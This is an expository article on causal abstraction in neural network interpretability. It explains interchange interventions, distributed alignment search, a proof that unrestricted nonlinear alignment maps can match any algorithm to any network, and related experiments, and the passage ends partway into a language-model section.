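# The non-linear representation dilemma for causal abstraction

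## How interventions test whether a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model and a simpler model of the same system. It holds when matching interventions on the two models have matching effects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms neural networks run, so their detailed model is a network and their simpler model is an algorithm that a person could write on a page. If the two match under intervention, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

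The formal definition comes from work on causality. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) examines when a high-level causal model, with variables such as a person's beliefs and desires, is a faithful summary of a low-level one, with variables such as the firing of single neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises the theory and proposes it as the foundation of interpretability research. Neural networks suit the theory unusually well because anyone with a copy of a network's weights can read and overwrite any number inside it exactly, whereas nobody can set every neuron in a brain to a chosen value.

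### One task, several algorithms

For this test, a network is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input into a vector of numbers, each later layer turns the previous layer's vector into a new one, and the last layer turns the vector it receives into a probability for each possible output. The vector of activations at a layer is the network's hidden state at that layer.

The usual small example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input consists of four objects, and the correct output is

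y = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))

The answer is true when both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. If letters stand for objects, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) and false for (A, B, C, C). In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) represented each object by four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per hidden layer until it answered almost every input correctly.

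A network could reach those answers in several ways. One algorithm, "both equality relations", first computes v1 = (x1 = x2) and v2 = (x3 = x4) and then compares the two. Another, "left equality relation", computes only v1 as a separate step and does everything else in one step. A third, "identity of first argument", copies x1 into a variable and does all the comparing in the final step. The three algorithms give the same output on every input, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in their high-level variables, the intermediate quantities that each computes.

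Interventions on those variables do distinguish them. The objects can be shapes, as in the worked example of Geiger and colleagues. The base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), which makes v1 true, v2 false and the output false. The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), which makes v1 false, v2 true and the output false. If we run "both equality relations" on the base input but give v2 its value from the source input, both variables are true and so is the output. A network that implements this algorithm must also output true after the corresponding change to its hidden state, although it outputs false on each input alone.

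Using the same base with a different source, (square, square, triangle, triangle), distinguishes the algorithms. If the variable is v1, importing its value from the source leaves the output false, because the first pair matches in both inputs. If the variable is the identity of the first object, importing it puts a square beside a pentagon, so neither pair matches and the output becomes true.

### Swapping part of a hidden state

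The variable v2 is explicit in the algorithm but not in the network's 16 activations, so a researcher must first propose where among them it is represented. Early studies proposed a set of neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a network with two hidden neurons to explain why swapping the activation of a single neuron can fail as a test. The network computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the input pair by 20 degrees; it then adds the two activations and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means true. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). An algorithm that holds each input in its own variable outputs true when the first variable is given its source value. In the network, the first neuron's activation is −0.34 on the base and 0.60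 on the source. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60 gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false, so the network seems to fail the test. But each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. If the researcher first rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are the inputs. The same swap then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and the network outputs true.

The rotation in this example is an alignment map. In general an alignment map, written φ, is an invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state as a vector of the same length, φ(h). The researcher divides the coordinates of φ(h) into blocks, one for each high-level variable and one for whatever remains. Let h(b) and h(s) be the hidden states at the chosen layer on the base input b and the source input s. Let m be a vector with a 1 at each coordinate claimed for the variable under test and a 0 everywhere else, and let ⊙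 stand for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The interchange intervention replaces the hidden state h(b) with

h′ = φ⁻¹( m ⊙ φ(h(s)) + (1 − m) ⊙ φ(h(b)) )

The formula first applies φ to both states. It then takes the claimed coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and applies the inverse of φ to get an ordinary hidden state, h′. The remaining layers run on h′ as usual. In the shapes example above, where m marks the block for v2, the network passes if it outputs true.

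Because φ is invertible, the intervention can give the later layers a vector of the kind they normally process. Invertibility also ensures that φ has no effect of its own, so when base and source are the same input, h′ equals h(b) and the network behaves as usual.

The contents of the leftover block depend on the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the block as activity that makes no difference to behaviour. This description fits "both equality relations", where v1 and v2 together determine the output, but not "left equality relation", where the leftover block must carry the information about x3 and x4 that the network still needs.

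One swap could succeed by chance, so researchers run many and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm outputs under the same swap. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing yields about 50%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) interprets a perfect score on every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm, though an experiment can only sample those interventions. When the score is below 100%, researchers usually claim that the algorithm approximately abstracts the network.

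### Learning the alignment map

Before 2023, researchers searched for alignments by trying candidate sets of neurons one at a time. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search for 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Their alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS), took 502 seconds on the same task.

DAS learns φ by gradient descent. The researcher picks a layer, an algorithm and the number of coordinates to assign to each variable, which is the intervention size. Each training example is a base input, one or more source inputs, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. The loss is

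L(φ) = − Σ log p( A(b, s) | h′ )

Here A(b, s) is the algorithm's output on base b with the variable's value taken from source s, and p is the probability that the network's remaining layers assign to that output when run from h′. The sum runs over the training examples. The loss is close to zero when the network confidently gives the algorithm's output and large when it confidently gives a different one. Training changes only φ, and the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers still choose the intervention size by hand, though Boundless DAS, a variant introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), learns it along with the rotation.

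The loss measures only whether the swaps produce the right outputs, without directly checking the value of v1 or v2 in the hidden state. φ can take any form that produces those outputs, within the class of functions the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues note that the method then treats a low loss as sufficient evidence for the abstraction. However, a low loss depends on both φ and the network, so judging how much the network contributes requires some estimate of what φ could do by itself.

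In the 2023 experiments φ was a rotation, and the results on hierarchical equality suggested that the network deserved most of the credit. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and an intervention size of eight, Geiger and colleagues obtained these values of IIA:

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality relation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
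| Identity of first argument | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores are somewhat generous because they are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation, but the pattern is clear. In the first layer, a rotation exists under which the network behaves exactly like "both equality relations", while the best score from the search over sets of neurons was 0.60. The perfect score is informative because the procedure did not guarantee it. With the same freedom, the procedure scored near chance for the identity of the first argument and for every algorithm in the third layer.

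A perfect score does not prove that the network stores the variable being tested. The same researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, as in "a man in a taxi" and "a man in a car". DAS found a block in the ninth layer that behaved perfectly as a variable for the relation between the two words. But a second rotation inside that block split it into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the block had scored perfectly even though the network had not yet computed the relation at that point. When the researchers tried the same split on the equality network's block for x1 = x2, the IIA stayed at chance, and they concluded that this network does store the relation itself.

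### Three hypotheses about storage

Choosing the map class, the set of functions φ may come from, means assuming something about how networks store variables. Sutter and colleagues set out three such assumptions and the map class for each.

Under the privileged bases hypothesis, individual neurons are the units of storage. The map φ is therefore the identity, φ(h) = h, and the only thing left to determine is which neurons belong to which variable. Sutter and colleagues assign them greedily, adding to each block the neuron that lowers the loss most. Researchers have found some support for the hypothesis, including individual neurons with a readable meaning and unusually large activations that line up with particular neurons. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is evidence against it.

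Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks store variables in linear subspaces of their hidden states, meaning lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A single neuron corresponds to a line along one axis. The corresponding φ multiplies the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects it without stretching it, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another. The 20-degree example and the original version of DAS both have this form. Most experimental work on causal abstraction has made the same assumption, often without stating it.

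Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, a network may store a variable in any way, such as along a curved surface or in the hidden state's distance from the origin, so the map class must include nonlinear invertible functions. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network (RevNet), a small neural network that splits its input vector into two halves and updates each in turn by adding a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same quantities in reverse order undoes the computation exactly, however complicated the learned functions are. More layers and a larger hidden size make the map more complex.

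The identity map is orthogonal, and every orthogonal map is invertible, so moving to a larger class of maps can never lower the best attainable IIA for any network. A higher score with a more flexible map may mean that the researcher has found a variable that a rotation missed, or only that the extra flexibility made the map easier to fit.

### What the definition requires

The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these classes. Its core is a consistency condition that Lorenz and Tull (2026) call "the fundamental rule of abstraction" in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. Let τ translate states of the low-level model into states of the high-level one. Intervening on the low-level model and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ first and then making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. The alignment map φ is one part of τ. It rearranges the hidden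 state into blocks, and another function reads each variable's value from its block.

Beckers and Halpern tightened an earlier definition under which two unrelated models could each count as a transformation of the other, given a convenient choice of probabilities and allowed interventions. In their version, τ determines which interventions correspond and must reach every state of the high-level model. Neither change requires τ to be linear. In one of their examples, the low-level model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy, so τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh). This τ is nonlinear, but the high-level model is still an abstraction of the low-level one as long as every intervention sets all three low-level variables together.

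Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, requires τ to assign each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets. Applied directly to a network, this requirement amounts to the privileged bases hypothesis. Distributed abstraction, the version DAS is based on, keeps the separate sets but lets φ transform the hidden state before it is divided. The general definition allows any invertible φ. Geiger, Wu and colleagues said in 2023 that their method would be well defined for nonlinear maps that are invertible and differentiable, and that such maps may suit a variable on a curved surface better than a rotation. They used rotations partly because nonlinear maps are hard to compute.

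Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later defended this openness on principle. They worry that the linear representation hypothesis is too restrictive to build into a theory, since it could rule out real structure in advance. They think experiments should be able to refute the claim that a particular way of dividing up a network is useful. Their defence therefore depends on whether experiments can refute such claims, which depends on how much freedom φ has.

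Experiments are also more restricted than the definition of strong abstraction, which covers every intervention on the algorithm's variables. Experimenters write into a block only values that the network produces on an actual input, or on an input under an earlier swap of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues call these input-restricted interventions. One practical reason for the restriction is that a hidden state is a vector of real numbers, and nobody can check all the values it might take.

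The other reason is that vectors in the block for v1 get their meaning, such as "true", only from inputs. Geiger and colleagues take the vector that an input produces in the block to stand for the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. A vector that no input produces has no assigned value, so the algorithm gives no prediction for what should happen when it is written into the block. If two inputs produce the same vector in the block but different values of the variable, the abstraction does not hold. Their example with three shapes has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 pairs of a base and one source and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, few enough for a computer to check one by one.

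The restriction applies to each block separately. The combined state h′ takes one block from the source and the rest from the base, so it need not be a natural state, meaning one that the network produces on some input. An experiment can therefore draw every swapped value from real inputs and still test the later layers on vectors they would never otherwise receive. The choice of φ determines which vectors those are.

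Sutter and colleagues proved, under assumptions they consider mild, that if φ may be any invertible function, every network passes the test for every algorithm, so passing provides no information about the network. If φ must be linear, a network can fail the test, but it may fail because it stores the variable nonlinearly rather than because it lacks the variable.

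## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues states that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network if the two together meet five assumptions. This means that each hidden layer has an invertible alignment map that gives an IIA of 100%, whichever inputs supply the swapped values and however many variables the researcher swaps at once. The maps apply only to the hidden layers. The input stays unchanged, and the answer is the output with the highest probability.

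The proof works because running a network on all its inputs produces only a sparse set of hidden states and leaves the rest of the space empty. Swapping coordinates between two states can create a combination that no input produces. An unrestricted φ can place that combination anywhere in the empty space, including at a point from which the network produces the right answer.

### The five assumptions

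The inputs must be countable, which means that they could all appear in a list, even an endless one. Texts are countable because a language model reads from a finite vocabulary of tokens (words and fragments of words), so there are finitely many texts of each length. There are also finitely many images of a fixed resolution. Hidden states, however, are vectors of real numbers, and the space of such vectors is uncountable. All the inputs and all the swaps between them therefore use only countably many states, which leaves uncountably many free. The assumption fails for a network that accepts arbitrary real vectors. Strictly speaking, it fails for the hierarchical equality task, whose inputs consist of 16 real numbers, although a computer can store only finitely many different real numbers.

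Every layer must also be injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different hidden states. If two inputs produced the same state, neither φ nor any other map could recover from it a variable on which they differ. The general design of neural networks does not guarantee injectivity. For example, the activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which can erase the difference between two inputs.

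The proof requires every output to be reachable from every layer, meaning that for each possible answer, the layer has some hidden state from which the remaining layers give that answer a strictly higher probability than any other. Otherwise a swap could require an answer that no hidden state produces. Because the layers are continuous and the probability is strictly higher, any small enough change to that state leaves the same answer most probable. Each answer is therefore produced by a whole ball of states, which contains uncountably many points.

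Language models can violate this assumption. They choose among tens of thousands of tokens using a hidden state with far fewer dimensions, so some tokens may never score highest, whatever the state. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) found that this rarely happens in practice, in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied the stronger property that a block of layers can produce every possible vector. They proved it for almost all weights in the normalised blocks that GPT-style models use, but not for softmax attention or small ReLU networks on their own.

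The fourth assumption is that the network has enough neurons in enough successive layers. Sutter and colleagues assign each high-level variable one coordinate, put any variable that depends on another in a later layer, and leave at least one coordinate in each layer unassigned, so a layer of 16 neurons can hold up to 15 variables. A network with fewer hidden layers than the algorithm has successive steps would not meet this assumption, but this is rarely a problem for models of the current size.

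Finally, the proof assumes that the network solves the task on every input. Without a swap, the network gives its ordinary output, and if that output is wrong, no choice of φ can correct it. Few trained networks are right on every input, but Sutter and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because researchers would have little reason to look for an algorithm in a network that cannot do the task.

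### How to construct the map

In the simplest case, the algorithm has one high-level variable, which the researcher assigns to one coordinate of one layer. The code of the hidden state h is the vector φ(h).

φ first gives each natural state a code that differs from every other natural state's code in every coordinate. If the network has a thousand inputs, each coordinate takes a thousand different values, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input. A researcher can then find the value of the high-level variable by working out which input the claimed coordinate belongs to and computing the variable from that input. Such codes always exist because the natural states are countable and each coordinate can take any real value.

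The researcher then replaces the claimed coordinate in the base's code with the one from the source's code. In the combined code, that coordinate identifies the source and the other coordinates identify the base, so no natural state has this code unless the base and source are the same input. The combined code also determines the variable's value on the source and everything about the base, which together determine the algorithm's output under the intervention.

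So far φ⁻¹ has no assigned value at the combined code. Sutter and colleagues assign it a hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's output. The state must not be natural or already assigned to another combined code. Such a state is always available, because uncountably many states lead to each output and the construction has used only countably many. Once φ⁻¹ maps the combined code to this state, the later layers run as usual and the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

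An alignment map must be invertible on the whole space, so φ must also be defined on vectors that no experiment will create. It can leave almost all of these unchanged. A few of them coincide with vectors now used as codes, and Sutter and colleagues describe a short procedure that moves these to positions the construction has vacated.

An algorithm with variables at several depths requires one such map per layer, and the proof builds them in order from input to output. Each map must also give codes to the states that swaps in earlier layers have created, but there are still only countably many states. Replacing every variable in a layer at once leaves the spare coordinate unchanged, so it still identifies the state that arrived from the layer below. It therefore preserves the base input and the values of all earlier variables, which later steps of the algorithm may need.

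### An example with four inputs

Let the inputs be pairs (a, b) of zeros and ones, and let the task be "exclusive or", written XOR, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are the same. The algorithm under test first copies a into a variable v and then computes

y = v XOR b

Suppose a network has solved the task by the time it reaches a layer with two neurons. The first neuron is 1 when the answer is 1 and −1 when the answer is 0. The second neuron is 1 when a is 1 and −1 when a is 0. The network then outputs 1 if the first neuron is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the second neuron has no effect on the output.

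The value of a is present in this layer, but nothing downstream uses it. The ordinary test detects this. If φ is the identity and the second neuron is the block for v, swapping that neuron never changes the network's output. The algorithm's output stays the same only when base and source have the same a, which is true of 8 of the 16 base-source pairs, so IIA is at chance.

The construction in the proof gives a different result. It numbers the inputs and repeats each number in both coordinates:

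| Input (a, b) | Hidden state | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 |

Let the first coordinate of the code be the block for v. A swap then produces a code with the source's number first and the base's number second. The algorithm takes a from the source and b from the base, so it gives these outputs:

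| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

In the four cells in bold, base and source are the same input. The code is therefore a natural one, so φ⁻¹ returns the natural state, and the network gives the right output because it solves the task. The other 12 codes belong to no input, so we can choose which states φ⁻¹ maps them to. The first neuron must be positive for the six codes that should output 1 and negative for the six that should output 0. So that no two codes share a state, we can set the second neuron to the two-digit number formed by the source and the base.

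For the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 0), the combined code is (3, 1). The algorithm sets v to 1, keeps b = 0 and outputs 1, so φ⁻¹(3, 1) is (1, 31). The first neuron is positive and the network outputs 1. The other 11 swaps work in the same way, and IIA is 16/16.

This procedure does not depend on the choice of variable. Another algorithm for the same task computes v = (a OR b) and then outputs 1 if v is true and a and b are not both 1. It differs from the first algorithm in seven of the 12 free cells. Reversing the sign of the first neuron in those seven states gives this algorithm an IIA of 16/16 too, without changing the network or the codes for the natural states.

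The 12 free cells can be filled with outputs in 2¹², or 4,096, ways. Each way corresponds to some algorithm that solves the task, because v can be a copy of the whole input and the final step can give any output when v and the actual input differ. Each of these algorithms has its own φ and a perfect score.

### Injectivity in real networks

Suppose the second neuron in the example were stuck at zero. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would then share one hidden state, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) would share another. With the base (0, 1), the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) would produce the same swapped state. But the algorithm y = v XOR b requires an output of 1 for the first source and 0 for the second, so one of the swaps must give the wrong output. The same conflict arises for every base and for both pairs of inputs, so no φ can score above 8/16. Causal abstraction can therefore still rule out some algorithms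 for networks that discard information, even when φ is unrestricted. How far the theorem applies in practice depends largely on how much information real networks discard.

Many components of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, discard information about arbitrary vectors. Layer normalisation, for instance, removes a vector's overall scale. The theorem requires only that actual inputs remain distinct, not that all possible vectors do. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes language models as not invertible in the strict sense, but invertible on the inputs they can receive.

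Sutter and colleagues proved (Theorem 2) that a transformer with random initial weights is injective at every layer with probability one. They consider two different hidden states entering a block of the transformer, which computes an update to each state and adds it to the original. If the two updates are equal, the sums differ because the original states did. If the updates differ, the sums can be equal only when one particular weight has the exact value that cancels the difference. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value. Since there are only countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

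This result covers untrained networks and treats the hidden states at all token positions together. In experiments, researchers often intervene at a single position, where the construction works only if the vector at that position identifies the whole text. Sutter and colleagues conjectured that it does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the last token, both at initialisation and after training.

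The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to transformers with smooth components, such as the activation function GELU, and with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. They fix two texts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. They rule out the first case by finding one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different final states. If the texts differ in their last token, they switch off everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start. If the texts differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token into the last position.

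Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 has probability zero of moving the weights into the exceptional set. One step of gradient descent is a real-analytic function of the weights, and it is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after random initialisation and any finite number of steps. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

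The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In the first layer of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

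The SIPIT algorithm recovers a text from its hidden states at one layer. It works from left to right, testing candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. For 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per text on average. SIPIT needs the states at all positions, so this result does not show that recovering a text from the last state alone is practical.

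Both proofs assume exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the analysis of last-token states to each layer separately. He noted that the guarantee doesn't cover training with low precision or clipped gradients, and that it doesn't formally cover networks with ReLU. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number with activations rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, but activations in those models can still vary finely, whereas rounding the activations can merge neighbouring states directly.

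Limited precision also affects the construction of φ, because a 32-bit coordinate has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token texts, so one such coordinate cannot identify every input. On real hardware, the map would need either several coordinates per variable or a restricted set of inputs, and an experiment tests only a restricted set anyway.

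Sutter and colleagues checked whether their equality network, which is not a transformer, ever gives two different inputs the same hidden state. They ran the trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no such pair. But some states were very close. The smallest estimated distance was 0.085 between inputs and 0.0003 between states in the third layer. For pairs that require different outputs, it fell only from 0.17 between inputs to 0.089 between third-layer states. The network had moved inputs it could treat alike closer together without merging them. The theorem holds however small these gaps are, though their size may matter for a map that has to be trained.

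Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses", because it means that information about the input is never missing from the hidden state, even when a search fails to find it. But injectivity is a problem for causal abstraction with an unrestricted φ. A hidden state that identifies the whole input contains every variable that can be computed from that input, including variables the network never uses, so finding a variable there is no evidence for one algorithm over another.

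### Networks that get the task wrong

Theorem 1 is about perfect abstraction, so it has to assume that the network solves the task. IIA is an average, however, and barely depends on this assumption. The count below is a new derivation from the construction, not a result of Sutter and colleagues.

Suppose that a network has n inputs, and that an experiment tests one variable on all n² pairs of a base and a source. In n of these pairs, base and source are the same input, and the network gives its ordinary answer under every φ. In the other n² − n pairs, the combined code belongs to no natural state, and φ⁻¹ can send it to a state with the required output. This step uses the distinctness of the hidden states and the reachability of the outputs, but never the network's own answers. If the network is wrong on k of its inputs, the best attainable score is therefore

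IIA = (n² − k) / n² = 1 − k/n²

A network that gets all four XOR inputs wrong can still match the algorithm on 12 of the 16 input pairs, or 75%. With 1,000 inputs, a network that is wrong on every one can reach 99.9%. An experiment that samples pairs at random from a large set of inputs would usually miss even that small loss, because it will almost never pair an input with itself.

Some of these successes look odd individually. Let the base be (0, 0) and the source (0, 1), with v = a as before. Both inputs have a = 0, so the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output, which is 0, the correct answer for the base. A network that is always wrong outputs 1 for this base, but after the swap it outputs 0. Replacing the value of a with an identical value has corrected the network's mistake, which can only be because φ⁻¹ supplied the correct answer.

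### Where the computation takes place

In the XOR example, φ⁻¹ carries out the last step of the algorithm, y = v XOR b. The part of the network after the swap checks the sign of one number and never combines an imported value of v with the base's value of b. φ turns the source and the base into labels, and φ⁻¹ works as a table that gives, for each pair of labels, a hidden state that makes the network output the algorithm's answer.

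Invertibility does not prevent this, because φ⁻¹ undoes φ only if nothing changes in between. The swap changes the vector before φ⁻¹ is applied, so φ⁻¹ acts on a mixed code that φ never produced from any input. What φ did to the natural states fixes the values of φ⁻¹ on the natural codes, but its values on the mixed codes are open to choice, and the score depends on those values.

For the three-shape task, which has 81 inputs, the table inside φ⁻¹ would have 6,480 freely chosen entries for a single variable. The network provides 81 distinguishable states and at least one state for each output. Networks that run quite different algorithms all provide these, so the perfect score does not show which algorithm a particular network runs.

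Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as "a form of extreme overfitting", because it requires perfect information about both the hidden states and the layers that follow. Their theorem proves that a suitable φ exists, but not that gradient descent could find one from a limited number of examples, or that the result would work on new inputs. The constructed map need not be smooth, and it may send two neighbouring codes to points that are far apart.

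The definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map φ to be invertible but does not limit how much of the algorithm φ may carry out, so it allows a lookup table. A defender of causal abstraction can fairly reply that nobody uses one in practice, but the definition does not rule it out. The reply also depends on the assumption that a flexible map, trained in the ordinary way to maximise IIA, will not end up doing the same job as the table.

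## Experiments with nonlinear maps on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds a φ with the same effect as the proof's lookup table. They repeated the 2023 experiments on hierarchical equality with a more flexible map, then moved on to language models. In each experiment, they measured IIA on swaps not used to train φ.

### A reversible network as the alignment map

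Their nonlinear map is the RevNet. If p and q are the two halves of the incoming vector, each layer computes

u = p + F(q)

w = q + G(u)

F and G are the learned functions, and the inverse is

q = w − G(u)

p = u − F(q)

F and G need not be invertible, because the layer's inverse only evaluates them forwards. Suppose both square their input. The state (1, 2) then gives u = 1 + 4 = 5 and w = 2 + 25 = 27. The inverse recovers q = 27 − 25 = 2 and then p = 5 − 4 = 1. Since each layer is invertible, a stack of them is also invertible.

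A swap breaks this cancellation. Suppose u is the block for the variable and the source state is (0, 1), with code (1, 2). Taking u from the source and w from the base gives the code (1, 27). The inverse then returns q = 27 − 1 = 26 and p = 1 − 676 = −675, which is far from both states. A trained F may be much milder than squaring, but after a swap it still acts on a value of q that depends on both the base and the source, so φ⁻¹ can combine information from the two inputs before the rest of the network runs.

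An orthogonal map lacks this freedom. Its swapped state is always h′ = h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b)), where P is a fixed projection onto the subspace claimed to encode the variable. The swap removes the base's component in that subspace and adds the source's, and the network's later layers must do any further combining.

### Hierarchical equality

Every trained copy of the three-layer equality network was correct on more than 99% of inputs. For each layer and each of the three algorithms, Sutter and colleagues compared the identity map, an orthogonal map and a RevNet with ten layers and a hidden size of 16. They gave each variable one, two or eight coordinates and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They trained each map on up to 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. Each pair of objects matched in half of the inputs, so the correct answer after a swap was "true" about half the time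 and chance accuracy was 50%.

The identity map generally scored lowest. Orthogonal maps reproduced the pattern reported in 2023, in which IIA for the "both equality relations" and "left equality relation" algorithms falls substantially in the third layer. The natural interpretation is that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. With the RevNet, IIA for these two algorithms was close to perfect in every layer.

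The third layer may have encoded both equalities in a form that no rotation could isolate. The distances between hidden states give this idea some support. Inputs where both pairs match and inputs where neither does require the same answer, so the network could have merged them, but it did not merge them completely. Among third-layer states that differed in at least one equality, the smallest estimated distance was 0.015, about 45 times the smallest distance between states that agreed on both. A flexible map φ can therefore still distinguish the cases, though this does not show that the later layers do.

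Untrained networks show roughly how much φ can contribute by itself. The largest RevNet that Sutter and colleagues tried on the first layer, with eight coordinates per variable, reached an IIA of over 80% for "both equality relations" in the best of five runs. Only φ had been trained using the correct answers, so the comparison must have come from φ, while the random layers supplied a usable copy of the input and turned vectors into outputs. Alignments were also easier to find in the later layers of untrained networks, whereas with orthogonal maps on trained networks, they are harder to find in later layers.

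Theorem 1 proves only that a map exists, and the lookup table in its proof has no entries for new inputs. The trained RevNets did well on swaps that were not in their training data, so they must have learned a map more regular than a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues leave open why this happens.

### Networks built to run a known algorithm

A high score on an ordinary trained network is hard to judge because nobody knows which algorithm the network really runs. An additional experiment in the paper's appendix avoids this problem. It uses a task with six objects, based on the distributive law of logic:

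y = ((x1 = x2) and (x3 = x4)) or ((x3 = x4) and (x5 = x6))

One algorithm, "And-Or-And", computes the two halves of this formula as variables and joins them with "or". Another, "And-Or", computes x3 = x4 as one variable and (x1 = x2) or (x5 = x6) as the other, then joins them with "and". Both give the same output on every input.

Sutter and colleagues first tested normally trained networks with 24 neurons per layer. They chose the swaps so that the required output differed from the base's output half the time, so a swap with no effect on the network would score 50%. With orthogonal maps, "And-Or" scored higher than "And-Or-And", especially in the later layers, where the score for "And-Or-And" approached 50%. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. On untrained networks, nonlinear maps often scored above 80%.

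They then reversed DAS by fixing φ as the identity and training the network's weights, so that one set of 12 neurons in the second layer behaved as each variable of "And-Or-And". They trained another network in the same way to run "And-Or". With identity and orthogonal maps, the second layer of each network matched its intended algorithm perfectly. The other algorithm scored about 75% on the "And-Or-And" network and about 65% on the "And-Or" network. With the RevNet, the difference almost vanished on the "And-Or-And" network, and both algorithms scored 100% on the "And-Or" network.

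The result for the "And-Or-And" network is surprising because its two intended variables do not contain everything that "And-Or" needs. Whenever x3 and x4 differ, both variables are false, whatever the other four objects are. If a swap sets (x3 = x4) to true in such a base, "And-Or" must output whether x1 = x2 or x5 = x6 holds in the base, which cannot be determined from the two false values. If the second layer had kept only those values, no φ could have passed this test. The near-perfect score therefore means that the layer still carried the missing information and the RevNet could use it, even though training had made the later layers respond to the variables of "And-Or-And".

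One could say that the network runs both algorithms, since the definition of causal abstraction allows more than one. But then a perfect score no longer shows which algorithm the network learned in training, whereas the simpler maps did identify it in both networks.

### Indirect objects in language models

For a more realistic test, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which a language model must identify who receives something. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". They compared only the first tokens of the two names to score the model, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

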